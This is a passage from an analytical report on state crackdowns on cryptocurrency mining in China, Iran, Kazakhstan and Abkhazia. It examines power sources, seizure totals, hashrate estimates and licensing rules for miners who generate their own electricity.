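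The central government then extended the ban on direct supply to the whole country, in a notice from the NDRC and ten other authorities dated 3 September, which the NDRC published on 24 September. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) summarizes the notice as barring generating companies, "especially small hydropower enterprises", from supplying mines from the grid or through special lines. Sichuan's notice had not spelled this out. The national notice also added a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour for mines still closing down, nearly as much as Zhang's miners paid for the power itself. The explicit ban on special lines was needed because a surcharge on grid bills doesn't affect mines that get their power directly from a station.

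Local officials had their own reason to act, because blocking new mines became one of the criteria for judging how well a local government saves energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

By the end of September, Yunnan had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations that supplied miners and told the stations to stop. Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining* reports that the province's energy authority said this would save about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average load of 228 megawatts, or 0.93 megawatts per station, enough for about 265 mining machines at each. The load was probably higher in the rainy season, since small stations produce much less in winter.

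The Bitcoin network used about 90 billion kilowatt-hours in 2021, and Barrett puts Yunnan's share of global mining at 5%. At that share, the province's mines would have used about 4.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a full year, and the 246 stations would have supplied nearly half of it. Direct supply therefore powered a large part of Yunnan's mining. Within four months of the first inspections, officials had identified these stations and ordered them to stop.

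The authority later announced that it had eliminated the illegal supply, but its figure counts orders given to stations, so we don't know how many stations obeyed or for how long. It is also doubtful how much power the orders saved. A station with a grid connection can send its power elsewhere, and Yunnan needed it. Barrett reports that drought had cut the province's hydropower in April to 11% below the 2019 level, while demand had risen 30% that year. But if a station has no grid connection, cutting off its miner may just send the water past the turbines.

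### Penalties against stations

Yingjiang's threat of forced demolition was the clearest penalty for a station that kept supplying mines. BeInCrypto's account of that order mentions no fine or loss of the station's licence. Sichuan demolished some mines after a Beijing court ruled on a mining contract and wrote to the provincial planning commission, but it is unclear how those mines got their power.

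Since the national notice, Chinese courts have also treated contracts for mining services as void, on the grounds that mining wastes energy and offends public order. By the same reasoning, a station owner who supplies a miner on credit probably can't sue for an unpaid bill. That makes selling power to miners secretly riskier, although payment in advance removes most of the risk.

Many stations were also vulnerable for reasons unrelated to mining. Sichuan had listed 5,131 small hydropower stations for environmental "rectification", and by 30 June 2021 it had suspended 1,360 of them, more than a quarter, Forkast reports. The suspensions overlapped with the mining ban, but no evidence links the two. According to Yicai Global, the clean-up was already under way in 2020 and targeted stations that lacked proper approvals and damaged the environment. It still gave officials leverage over station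 owners, because an owner whose paperwork was in doubt had good reason not to defy them by selling power to a miner.

### How far did mining fall?

Nobody can count the world's mining machines, so analysts estimate hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear. The software publishes a number called the difficulty, which fixes how many guesses a block takes on average:

hashrate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds per block

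Bitcoin's mining difficulty was 126.23 trillion in late July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). At that difficulty, producing one block every 600 seconds, as planned, requires about 904 exahashes (904 quintillion guesses) a second. ChinaTechNews reports an actual rate of about 868 exahashes a second, so blocks were taking about 25 seconds longer than planned.

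Luck affects this estimate. The network aims for 144 blocks a day, but the daily number typically varies by about 12 in either direction. A one-day estimate can therefore be 8% too high or too low even if no machine has changed, and the error grows when blocks are scarce. Averages over a week or more are more reliable.

Bitcoin's hashrate fell by about 70% in 2021, far too large a drop to be chance. It reached a low of 57.47 exahashes on 27 June, a week after the Sichuan deadline, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December, it was back at 193.64 exahashes, close to its level before the ban.

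China's recorded share of mining is too small to explain a fall of that size. Estimates based on mining-pool data put it at about 46% in April 2021. If every Chinese machine had stopped, hashrate should have dropped to around 105 exahashes, but it fell nearly to half that level. The one-day low may exaggerate the fall, and the 46% estimate may have been too low. AFP put China's share at nearly 80%, which fits the low better, but it gave no method for the figure.

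Another widely repeated number, that the closures shut more than 90% of Chinese mining, has a weaker basis. It came from Shentu Qingchun, the head of a blockchain company, who told the Global Times that he based it on the curbs in Sichuan, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Yunnan. He was adding up provinces that had announced measures before anyone knew how well they had worked, and Yunnan's measures were still only inspections.

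### Why China's share seemed to drop to zero

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of world mining at zero in July and August 2021, then at 22.29% in September and 21.11% in January 2022. The figures come from cooperating mining pools, which reported where their customers appeared to be connecting from. Miners can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from another country. The problem is visible in the centre's estimates of 3.06% for Germany and 1.97% for Ireland, where it knew of no significant mines.

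The centre doubted that so much mining could have restarted within a month, since underground miners need time to find or build suitable sites. It thought many miners had more likely kept going and hidden their location during the summer, then become less careful once the immediate danger had passed. If so, the figure of zero mostly reflects miners' fear of being found.

The September figure corresponds to 30.47 exahashes, about a third of the roughly 89 that China would have had before the ban at a 46% share. Some miners were probably still using VPNs to appear to be abroad, so the true figure may have been higher. But the worldwide total, which VPNs can't affect, had also fallen sharply, so a large part of Chinese mining had stopped.

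These data do not show what powered the mines that survived. The centre lists off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways covert miners avoided detection. Some miners also used state institutions' electricity, as the network scans in Zhejiang and Jiangsu had shown. Before 2021, direct supply mainly saved miners money, but afterwards it also kept their electricity use out of the utility's records.

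### Where the machines went

Many miners left China. Caixin Global reported that one company planned to move to Kazakhstan and another to Europe and North America. A Sichuan insider told the Global Times that miners were scrambling to find space abroad for their machines. By early September 2021, worldwide hashrate had risen as much as 55% from its early July level, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021).

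The United States gained the most hashrate after the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that American hashrate rose from 26.18 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 70.97 in January 2022, and that Kazakhstan's peaked at 27.31 in October 2021, before the power shortages there. The summer figures for both countries may include some Chinese miners using VPNs, but VPNs don't affect the global total, which reached 248.11 exahashes per second in February 2022, more than before the ban.

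### The return of mining in China

Mining in China never stopped completely, and by 2025 it was growing again. The mining company Luxor put China's share at 14.05% in late 2025, or about 145 exahashes, third behind the United States and Russia, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). The Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) also gives 14%, but that figure comes from Luxor's data service, so it isn't independent. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that the data company CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20%.

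By Luxor's figure, China had more hashrate in 2025 than before the ban, but probably used less electricity to produce it. Producing 145 exahashes would take about 1.15 million machines like those at the example site, drawing about 4 gigawatts. Newer machines would need about 1.9 gigawatts. Before the ban, 46% of the network's consumption came to roughly 4.7 gigawatts.

Miners told Reuters that surplus electricity in Xinjiang and Sichuan was encouraging new underground projects. A boom in data-centre construction also helped by leaving some provinces with more capacity than they could use. TheEnergyMag writes that Chinese mining "moved off-grid" after 2021, but the article doesn't identify the mines' power sources, so the phrase may only mean that mining became hidden. Equipment suppliers told the publication that they were shipping machines to Xinjiang, which covers a sixth of China and has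 vast, sparsely populated areas. Luxor's data can't be used to check this because they aren't broken down by region.

In December 2025, word spread of a new crackdown in Xinjiang. Jack Kong, the head of the chip company Nano Labs, said that at least 400,000 machines had shut down and that global hashrate had dropped by 100 exahashes in a day. Harper (2025) confirmed the closures with industry sources and put the drop in power use at 1.3 gigawatts in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*.

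Data from individual pools suggested a much smaller loss. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that two pools serving mainly North American miners lost about 200 exahashes in the same period, when a cold snap led American mines to cut their power use. Pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 exahashes, but they also have customers abroad, and most recovered within days. Only SpiderPool remained down, by about 20 exahashes. At Harper's ratio of power to hashrate, that loss represents about 260 megawatts, or the power used by 52 sites the size of the example.

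Pool data could also miss closures. TheEnergyMag suggests some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off during the inspections and restarted after the officials left. Mining of litecoin, a smaller currency that also uses proof of work, fell by about a fifth and didn't recover that week, so bitcoin figures alone may have understated the effect. It is unclear from the accounts whether the affected mines got their power from the public grid or a nearby power plant.

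On 6 February 2026, the central bank and seven other authorities renewed the ban. According to *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026), officials must find and close existing mining projects and strictly forbid new ones. The government evidently still expected to find mines nearly five years after the first closures.

Worldwide hashrate fell in 2026, but that is poor evidence that this order worked. ChinaTechNews reports a drop of about 12% from the late-2025 peak by July and attributes it to poor earnings and to companies moving their power capacity to AI. The drop was more than 130 exahashes, over six times the lasting loss after the Xinjiang inspections. Without regional data, it would be hard to distinguish the effect of a successful Chinese campaign from that of poor conditions for miners generally.

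### Does the ban prove that a state can end self-powered computing?

China showed that a mine without a utility connection can still be easy to stop if it buys its power from someone else. Yunnan had to persuade 246 station owners rather than the miners. The owners had valuable property in fixed locations, and many could sell their power to the grid instead.

A miner with his own generator has no such supplier, so officials would have to cut off his fuel or go to the site. The Yingjiang order is the nearest Chinese example, since it covered machines on the power stations' own premises. The county relied on the threat of demolition, which can work however a mine gets its power, but officials must find the site and send people there.

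The Chinese authorities also had advantages that many governments lack. They owned the main grid companies and many of the generators, and could order local officials to search for mines on a week's notice. A station owner was unlikely to keep a mine running while he fought an order to close it in court.

Miners could also ship their machines to countries where mining was legal and start earning again within months, so moving was often a better choice than hiding. If every likely destination had banned mining at the same time, more miners might have stayed and looked for a hydropower station where they could mine unnoticed. The speed of the 2021 closures is therefore weak evidence of how fast a state could stop operators who had nowhere else to go.

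The return of mining could mean that the state couldn't find the remaining sites, or that it had largely stopped trying. TheEnergyMag favours the second explanation for remote parts of Xinjiang. It says officials there tolerated mines whose owners kept quiet, until some owners began to boast about them on social media. Local governments with surplus electricity have a reason to tolerate illicit mines, since the mines still pay for their power. But a mine beside a remote power station is also hard to find, and the evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right.

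## What did Iran seize, and were miners with their own power plants treated differently?

Since 2019 Iran has licensed mines that pay a high price for their energy, whereas China set out to end mining altogether. Iran's state electricity company, Tavanir, searches for unlicensed mines running on subsidised power. Licensed miners may generate their own electricity, but the rules tie the price of their gas to export prices, and accounts of the 2021 national mining ban mention no exemption for miners with their own power plants. The authorities have seized about 250,000 machines, and none of the documented raids involved an off-grid site.

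### Licences and the price of energy

Before 2019, Iranian miners usually paid under 2 cents per kilowatt-hour for subsidised industrial power, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *State Document Reveals Details of Iran’s Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations*. In August 2019 the cabinet recognised mining as an industry and withdrew the subsidy. Cryptonewz reported that miners would pay export prices for electricity, or for natural gas if they generated their own power. Mines would also have to be at least 30 kilometres from most towns.

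The industry ministry then drafted detailed rules, which dropped the distance limit. A miner needed one permit to set up and another to operate, each valid for 12 months, and had to declare the number, type and power use of the machines. The ministry would license only sites of at least 30 kilowatts, or about nine machines at 3.5 kilowatts each, so someone with a few machines at home couldn't get a licence.

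Miners could take power from the grid, private power plants, renewable sources or gas-fired generators. Grid electricity would cost the average export price, which Hamed Salehi, a blockchain researcher, put at 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gas was priced at 70% of the average export price.

A miner could save money by burning gas on those terms. If Iran exported gas at 20 cents per cubic metre, a miner would pay 14. The 5-megawatt example site would then spend about $4,400 a day on gas, or 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus the cost of its engines. The same electricity from the grid would cost $6,600 at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The gap could have been far wider in summer, because the energy ministry was rumoured to want more than 17 cents for grid power in the four warmest months.

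Salehi told Bitcoin Magazine that the prices would drive honest operators underground and lead people to plug in a few machines at home. Some large miners were already leaving for countries such as Georgia and Kazakhstan. Sykes (2021) reported in *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts* that 85% of Iranian mining was unlicensed by May 2021.

### Power plants that mine

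In July 2020, Tavanir announced that power plants could mine too if they had a licence, paid the approved tariffs and used no subsidised fuel, according to Asia Times. Plants received cheap fuel to supply the public, so a plant that burned it for mining would cost the state as much as a miner on subsidised grid power.

Asia Times reported that the state holding company for thermal power plants then said it would invite miners to bid for the output of three plants. This is the nearest Iranian equivalent to the direct deals with Chinese dams, although the seller was the state, which could have cut off the power without a search or a raid. It is unclear whether the sale went ahead, or whether the miners would have taken the power at the plants or over the grid.

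The industry ministry must also consult the energy ministry before issuing a mine's operating permit, which gives the energy ministry a chance to check the power source (Zarghani Shiraz, Shirazian and colleagues, 2026, *The Capacity of Iran's Legal System to Prevent the Environmental Impacts*). Under a decision from the winter of 2020–21, licensed mines pay the export rate for electricity, halved outside peak hours, and may not use any at peak times. The decision concerns the electricity supplied to mines, and it is unclear how it would apply to a site with its own generators and no grid connection.

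Miners using renewable power at first had to use an on-site plant or buy from one in the same province, until a 2022 decree let them buy from anywhere in the country over the national grid and waived the transmission fee, according to Financial Tribune's *Revised Rules Ease Access of Cryptominers to Renewables*. That gave miners less reason to build their own plants.

By contrast, Iran's current development plan, adopted in 2024, allows large electricity users to build plants for their own needs. Zarghani Shiraz and colleagues argue that licensed mines could qualify, but only through interpretation of the plan. They also found that Iran has no integrated system for recording where mines get their electricity, so it is hard to tell how many licensed mines have used any of these options.

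### The summer shutdowns

On 26 May 2021, after blackouts in several large cities, President Hassan Rouhani banned cryptocurrency mining until 22 September. Iran then had 50 licensed mines, which used 209 megawatts in total, an average of about 4.2 megawatts each. Sykes describes a ban on mining itself, with no exception for miners who generated their own power. On 22 September the government lifted the ban for licensed miners, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

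Neither account mentions an order for miners' power plants to supply the grid instead, which only plants with a grid connection could have done.

In June 2022 the energy ministry planned another power cut for all 118 licensed mines to prevent blackouts, according to Bitcompare's *Iran Confiscates Over 9,400 Illegal Mining Rigs Operating in Tehran*. The cut would not have stopped a mine with its own generators, but officials could have threatened its permit, which had to be renewed every year. Kazakhstan's rules, by contrast, explicitly exempted power that miners generated themselves.

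### From a tip to a confiscation

Tavanir's regional distribution companies do much of the searching for unlicensed mines. Inspectors look for heavy electricity use at abandoned homes, empty shops and warehouses, and treat surveillance cameras outside as a warning sign, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). Tavanir also pays informants, and by July 2025 it was offering up to 200 million toman (about $2,300). Sykes reports that the government enlisted spies to find machines hidden in places ranging from homes to mosques. Some operators have used tunnels, buried their machines or tapped power lines directly, according to CoinGeek's *Iran launches crackdown on illegal BTC mining operations*.

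Mines on the grid can be found through the disturbances they cause. In July 2025, residents near Ahvaz, in southwestern Iran, complained that their voltage kept dropping. The local distribution company traced the fault to an abandoned factory in the village of Khabineh, where it confiscated 108 mining machines. At 3.5 kilowatts each, they would have drawn about 380 kilowatts, enough to disturb a village line.

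Gas shortages can prompt the same kind of search. While gas was restricted, the distribution company in Khuzestan, the province around Ahvaz, spent two days looking for illegal electricity connections and found six mines with 221 machines, IranWire reports. The machines used 530 kilowatts, or 2.4 kilowatts each. The inspectors searched the electricity network to save gas because most of the gas that miners use is burned in public power stations.

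After a raid, the authorities disconnect the site and prosecute the operator. A Tavanir spokesperson said in January 2021 that unlicensed miners on subsidised power would be fined the amount of the loss they had caused the grid, according to CoinDesk. Bitcoin News' *Iran Continues Crackdown on Illegal Crypto Mining, Seizes Hundreds of Mining Rigs* reports that Tavanir later complained that the penalties were too weak to deter anyone. Such a fine leaves a miner no worse off than if he had paid full price from the start, and most miners are never caught. Losing his machines costs him much more than the fine. In Alborz province, west of Tehran, power company staff also stopped a vehicle carrying 26 machines.

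### The running totals

Officials publish totals often, but rarely for the same area or period.

| Date | Seized or closed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2021** | 1,620 sites, using 250 MW | Nationwide, over 18 months |
| **January 2021** | 45,000 machines, using 95 MW | Nationwide |
| **Apparently late 2021** | 221,390 machines at 5,756 sites | Nationwide, one Tavanir count |
| **2025** | 240,000 machines | Nationwide, "in recent years" |
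| **July 2025** | Over 250,000 machines | Six provinces named |
| **2025** | 1,465 machines at 104 sites | Tehran province only |

The count of 45,000 machines comes from Unlock Blockchain, and the count of 240,000 comes from bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount*. The January 2021 totals of 45,000 machines and 1,620 sites don't fit together well. The 45,000 machines drew 2.1 kilowatts each, and at that rate the power used by the 1,620 sites would have run nearly 120,000 machines. Tavanir may have disconnected many sites without taking all their machines, or the two totals may cover different periods.

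If the later figures belong to one series, the authorities seized about 176,000 machines in 2021 but fewer than 30,000 in the next three and a half years. Seizures may have slowed, or officials may have changed what they count. Only six provinces, including Tehran and Isfahan, are named with the July 2025 figure, so it may not be a national total.

Most of these sites were small. The 5,756 sites averaged 38 machines each, and those in Tehran were even smaller. Blockworks' *It’s Over 9,000* reports that the largest seizure was 7,000 machines from a single illegal farm. At 2.1 to 3.5 kilowatts each, those machines would have needed 15 to 25 megawatts, three to five times the load of the example site.

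When accounts of these raids mention a power source, it is always the public grid, usually at a subsidised price or through an illegal connection. None describes inspectors closing a mine that ran on its own generators. The totals may include a few such mines, since officials seldom publish details of individual raids, but there is no documented example of how Iran would treat one.

### How many machines were left?

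According to Iran International, Tavanir said in July 2025 that more than 900,000 illegal machines had been running. It based this estimate on a 2,400-megawatt fall in national electricity use during an internet outage linked to the conflict with Israel. The inference is reasonable, since miners cut off from their pools may well switch off their machines. The figures imply about 2.7 kilowatts per machine, which is plausible for Iran's older equipment.

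But a war and an internet outage also close offices, shops and factories. If those closures caused half of the fall, the same method would give 450,000 machines. Licensed mines would also have lost their connections, and their machines shouldn't be counted as illegal.

Another official statement from 2025 put the total at 427,000 machines, 95% of them, or about 406,000, illegal. If each illegal machine draws 3.45 kilowatts, together they draw 1,400 megawatts, the same as the estimated total for unlicensed mining. The number of machines seized over several years therefore equals about 60% of the illegal machines still running by one estimate, and under 30% by the other.

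Estimates of the power used vary just as widely. In July 2025 one Tavanir official estimated nearly 2,000 megawatts, while the company's chief executive said that year that it could be as much as 3,000. Tavanir had put the figure at almost 2,000 megawatts in late 2021, after its largest known wave of seizures. Either miners replaced the machines as fast as the authorities took them, or the estimates were too imprecise to show the difference.

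Tavanir has a reason to favour high numbers, because blaming illegal miners for blackouts is more convenient than blaming ageing power stations or a lack of fuel. By its own account, mining caused at most a fifth of the power shortage in 2025. The December 2024 blackouts came after the air-conditioning season, when fuel reserves had plummeted, according to Naharnet (2024).

Data from mining pools are no better as a check. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put Iran's share of world hashrate at up to 7.5% in 2021 but only 0.2% in January 2022, according to Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges*. At the network's average power use in 2021, 0.2% is about 20 megawatts, a hundredth of Tavanir's estimate and a tenth of what the licensed mines alone had used the previous May. Iranian miners have strong reasons to hide their location from foreign pools,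 since their country is under sanctions and most of them have no licence. The true figure is almost certainly well above 20 megawatts, but these data can't show by how much.

### Mines with powerful protectors

Many Iranians suspect that the authorities raid small miners while well-connected ones keep operating. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Salehi predicted in 2019 that the new prices would drive out large private miners and leave state-linked ones, many of whom still received subsidies. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes companies from countries such as Turkey and China opening large mining farms in Iran with tacit or full government approval. That approval doesn't prove they were protected from raids, because foreigners could apply for licences under the 2019 rules.

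The state also has a motive to shelter some miners. Mining turns domestic energy into a currency that can pay for imports despite sanctions, and a law announced in August 2022 allowed businesses to use cryptocurrency for that purpose, according to Central Banking's *Iran legalises crypto for imports*. In June 2026 the United States sanctioned Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, accusing it of moving hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of the armed forces, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). The accusation concerns payments and doesn't show that the Guards run mines.

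The largest raid adds to the suspicion, because a site drawing 15 megawatts or more needs a heavy grid connection, and it's hard to see how a distribution company could overlook one for long. Someone inside the company may have helped, although an old factory could already have had a suitable connection. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Better evidence would be a named mine that kept running through the 2021 ban with officials' knowledge, and none of these accounts identifies one.

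### A penalty for unauthorised fuel

Officials still described illegal mining as a serious problem in 2026. In June the deputy energy minister said there were plans to find and close illegal mines. In October a member of parliament said unauthorised mining cost Iran $2.5 billion a year (عسگری, 2026, *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز سالانه 2.5میلیارد دلار به کشور خسارت می‌زند*). If unlicensed mines used 2,000 megawatts all year, the cost would be 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, at least twice Salehi's estimate of the export price in 2019. The $2.5 billion figure probably includes wider costs, such as blackouts, or is based on a higher estimate of mining.

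On 2 December 2026, Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill that would punish anyone who uses electricity, gas or other fuel for mining without authorisation. Offenders would pay two to four times the value of what they used and lose their equipment, and repeat offenders could go to prison, according to the Russian news agency Prime. The government had drafted heavier penalties in the spring of 2022, but aimed them at miners using subsidised electricity. Because the new bill also covers gas and other fuel, it would apply to miners who burn them in their own generators.

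How severe the payment would be depends on how the energy is valued. Tavanir estimates that consumers pay only a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce. If the courts used the subsidised price, a miner who paid four times that amount would still have covered less than half of the production cost, and losing his machines would be the heavier penalty. Prime also reports that one of Iran's vice-presidents warned that a gas shortage could force limits on factories and power stations, which gives the government more reason to pursue miners who burn gas themselves.

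## How did Kazakhstan and Abkhazia treat miners with their own generation?

Kazakhstan and Abkhazia restricted mining because their grids were short of electricity, so at first neither had much reason to stop miners who generated their own. Kazakhstan's 2023 law lists off-grid generation among the power sources miners may use. Abkhazia's 2018 ban covered only mines on the state utility's network, so miners could still use small private hydropower stations. Lawmakers moved to end this in December 2024. When accounts of cut-offs and raids in either place mention a mine's power source, it is the public grid.

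### Kazakhstan's winter of cut-offs

When China closed its mines in 2021, Kazakhstan had cheap power just across the border. It had about 18% of world hashrate that year, according to the Cambridge figures cited in JURIST's *How Kazakhstan's New Digital Asset Law Could Pave the Way*. At the October peak of 27.31 exahashes a second, its mines would have drawn about 1.4 gigawatts at the network's average efficiency, though the true load may have been higher because some of the machines were old. BIT Mining, a Chinese company, said in August that it had delivered 7,849 machines to Kazakhstan, according to Forkast's *Kazakhstan, hotbed for crypto mining, mulls restrictions amid power shortages*. Each made about 37 trillion guesses a second, less than a third of the rate of a machine at the example site.

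Some of the mines were very large, including one that was using 130 megawatts in October 2021 to run 50,000 machines, as much power as 26 of the 5-megawatt example sites. Disconnecting one customer that size frees a lot of power for a grid that is short of it. That autumn, the energy minister said KEGOC, the national grid operator, should have the right to limit mines' consumption.

Mines in the south were already losing their power supply. Didar Bekbauov, a co-founder of the mining company Xive, told Forkast that one of its farms had been off for three weeks, halting almost half of the company's mining. He was looking into gas generators, wind turbines and solar panels to mine off the grid. The cut-offs gave miners a reason to generate their own power more than a year before the law encouraged them to.

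Fortune (2022) reports that in October the government announced that it would ration electricity to existing mines, and it set very low limits for newcomers. In January 2022 the authorities shut down the country's internet during violent protests, which cut the mines off from their pools. The effect on the Bitcoin network suggested that Kazakhstan was still producing 12% or more of the world's new bitcoin. The researcher Alex de Vries told Fortune this showed that the government "hasn't had much success limiting Bitcoin mining".

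Twelve per cent of the world's hashrate in late December 2021 is about 23 exahashes per second, 15% below Kazakhstan's October peak. But chance can shift a one-day estimate of world hashrate by 8%, so a brief drop is a poor measure of one country's share. Kazakhstan's true share could have been well above or below 12%.

On 24 January KEGOC cut off registered miners altogether. A blackout hit southern Kazakhstan and neighbouring countries the next day. The authorities blamed mining, but if the registered mines were off by then, either the grid had other problems or the cause was unregistered mines, which KEGOC couldn't disconnect because it didn't know about them.

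Inspectors then searched for those mines. In February the energy ministry said it had identified 13 of them with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts, an average of about 15.5 megawatts each. In March the Financial Monitoring Agency, which investigates economic crime, said 106 mines had stopped work, about half of them voluntarily, and that it had seized some 67,000 pieces of equipment. If these were all mining machines and each drew 2.6 kilowatts, like those at the 130-megawatt farm, they used about 174 megawatts, an eighth of the estimated load at the October peak.

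These were industrial sites, whereas the illegal mines that Iran's Tavanir counted had an average of 38 machines. The industrial sites, like Iran's largest illegal farm, needed high-capacity grid connections, which a power company could hardly miss unless its own staff were helping.

### Four permitted sources of power

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed a law on digital assets in February 2023, and it took effect on 1 April. Under the law and its companion amendments, miners need a three-year licence, must install automatic electricity meters and may buy power only within a quota, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023). Daniyar Mubarakov, the president of the country's mining association, described the permitted power sources in an April 2025 interview with Interfax-Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan is shifting from restricting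 cryptocurrency mining to its developing*. The last column of the table is inferred from how power from each source reaches the mine.

| Permitted source | Limit on the amount | What officials could do in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| **Surplus grid power** | Quota equal to national generation minus other consumption | Offer none for sale |
| **Imported power** | No quota | Refuse to carry it over the grid |
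| **Renewable plants without state investment agreements** | No quota | Cut off any power that travels over the grid |
| **Own generation off the grid** | No quota | Nothing through the grid; they would have to use the licence or go to the site |

JURIST describes the quotas as covering every power source on the list. Mubarakov says they apply only to the national surplus, which makes more sense because an off-grid generator neither adds to that surplus nor draws on it.

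Miners bid for the surplus in an ascending-price auction on a central exchange. Surplus power is usually available only at night, whereas a miner with his own generator can run 24 hours a day. If the example site could buy surplus power for eight hours a day, it would earn about $2,100 instead of $6,300, and its machines would sit idle for the other sixteen hours while newer models made them obsolete.

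Miners who generate their own power also pay less tax. The tax is 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour on electricity from KEGOC's grid and 1 tenge on electricity from off-grid sources. The example site would pay about $470 a day on the grid and $235 off it. The saving is under 4% of the site's income, but many miners have profit margins no larger than that.

Kazakh law requires even off-grid miners to use accredited pools with a physical presence in the country, and the state tracks bitcoin production through them. Pools measure how much hashrate each customer contributes, so officials can estimate a licensed mine's size even if it has no utility meter. Since 2025, miners have had to sell at least 75% of what they produce through exchanges licensed by Astana's financial centre. These rules help the state monitor off-grid miners who want to stay legal, but an unlicensed miner can connect to a foreign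 pool.

Mubarakov says miners in Kazakhstan officially produced 3,290 bitcoin in 2024. The whole network produced about 215,000, so the country's recorded share was roughly 1.5%, down from 18% three years earlier. The official count omits miners who use unapproved pools, so the real decline was probably smaller. The number of registered miners fell from 195 in 2022 to 55 in 2024 and was 64 at the time of the interview. Of those 64, 35 owned only machines, which they kept in other companies' buildings.

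It is unknown how many of the 64 generated their own power. Miners were allowed to run off-grid, but that option seems to have been hard to use. They had no settled way to get the cheapest fuel, gas that producers would otherwise flare, and Mubarakov was still asking for clear rules that would let them set up at oil and gas fields to burn it. He estimated that such sites could supply about 100 megawatts, enough for 20 sites like the example.

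### Miners who pay for power stations

Kazakhstan next planned to have miners and other data centres pay for new generation that the grid could share. Under the "70/30" model, private investors finance the modernisation or expansion of an existing power station. They may sell up to 70% of the added capacity directly to large customers such as data centres and miners, and the rest goes to the national grid. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development argues in *Kazakhstan Implements the «70/30» Model for Energy Infrastructure Modernization* that this adds capacity without using state funds or raising household tariffs.

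If investors add a 100-megawatt unit, data centres can take 70 megawatts, enough for 14 sites using about 5 megawatts each, and the public gets the other 30. A miner who builds an off-grid plant of the same size neither draws power from the grid nor adds any, so a government short of electricity gains more from the shared plant.

It also leaves officials with more control. A 70/30 station is connected to the grid, so in an emergency the grid operator could physically take some of the data centres' share, which it could not do with an islanded generator's output. The investors' contracts might not allow this, since investors who have paid for the plant would presumably ask for protection against it.

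A law on telecommunications and data centres now gives the model a legal basis and designates data centres as strategic facilities. But the only project the ministry mentions is a new power station that an investor is considering in the northern city of Ekibastuz. The ministry says a technical assessment found the project feasible and that the investment terms are still under discussion.

In 2026 Kazakhstan also drew up rules for "strategic" mining. Miners will get ten-year contracts with Ekibastuz GRES-1, a large existing power station, for up to 300 megawatts in total, at no more than the station's maximum tariff. In return they will give the state 10% of the cryptocurrency they mine, after electricity, transmission and related costs. The terms appear in Orda.kz's *Electricity in Exchange for Crypto*.

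Each company must own a data centre of at least 150 megawatts, so there is room for only two running at full capacity. Each machine must make at least 150 trillion guesses a second, which rules out the model in the running example, which makes 126 trillion.

Under these contracts the miner buys from a named station, but the electricity evidently travels over the national grid, because the rules require technical specifications for a grid connection and allow miners to deduct transmission charges. So KEGOC could still cut these mines off.

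The scheme suggests that a state with a strained grid won't always push miners towards their own generation. Four years after it cut miners off, Kazakhstan was preparing to sell them grid power again, on terms that gave the state a share of their earnings and so a reason to keep the mines running. Orda.kz reports that a miner risks losing part of its quota if it uses at least 5% less electricity than agreed and could have avoided the shortfall.

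### Abkhazia's bans and its full warehouse

Abkhazia depends on the Inguri hydropower plant, whose output drops every winter with the water level. The government covers the shortfall with Russian electricity, which it can barely afford. In December 2018 it banned mining but neglected to ban imports of the machines, according to Khashig's *Abkhazia without electricity and business above all*. Officials later restricted imports too. By September 2021 they had seized 6,000 machines and acknowledged that miners still had 30,000, according to Digitalmoneybox's *Abkhazia Extends Internet Restrictions for Cryptocurrency Miners*. At 3.5 kilowatts each, those 30,000 machines would have drawn 105 megawatts.

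The authorities then targeted the big mines. In autumn 2024 the energy minister, Dzhansukh Nanba, said that no large farms were still running, although a test by the state utility, Chernomorenergo, had found that mining still used 40 to 45 megawatts (quoted in Alper, *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down 'All Large Crypto Mining Farms'*). That is enough power for about 12,000 machines, which would have been scattered among flats, houses and barns if the large farms had all closed.

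JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* describes a man it calls Beslan, who kept a mining machine on a balcony in Sukhumi, the capital. He bought it in the summer of 2024 for 150,000 roubles ($1,500) and expected it to pay for itself in six months. When the power cuts began that autumn, he ignored the government's appeal to switch off. He left a heater off instead, reasoning that the machine used no more electricity than an oil heater. Police came while he was at work, took the machine and filmed his home for the television news.

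Officials did not always keep the machines they seized. For a time they stored the equipment and fined owners 200,000 roubles for each kilowatt of power, then returned some machines to owners who promised to move their farms out of Abkhazia, JAMnews reports. Parliament later allowed courts to confiscate machines. By early 2025 the state energy inspectorate's warehouse was full, but staff could burn the machines only with a court order. Otar Khetsia, the head of customs, thought confiscating and destroying machines was the most effective method. He doubted that new laws would help because, in his view, Abkhazia was not even catching murderers.

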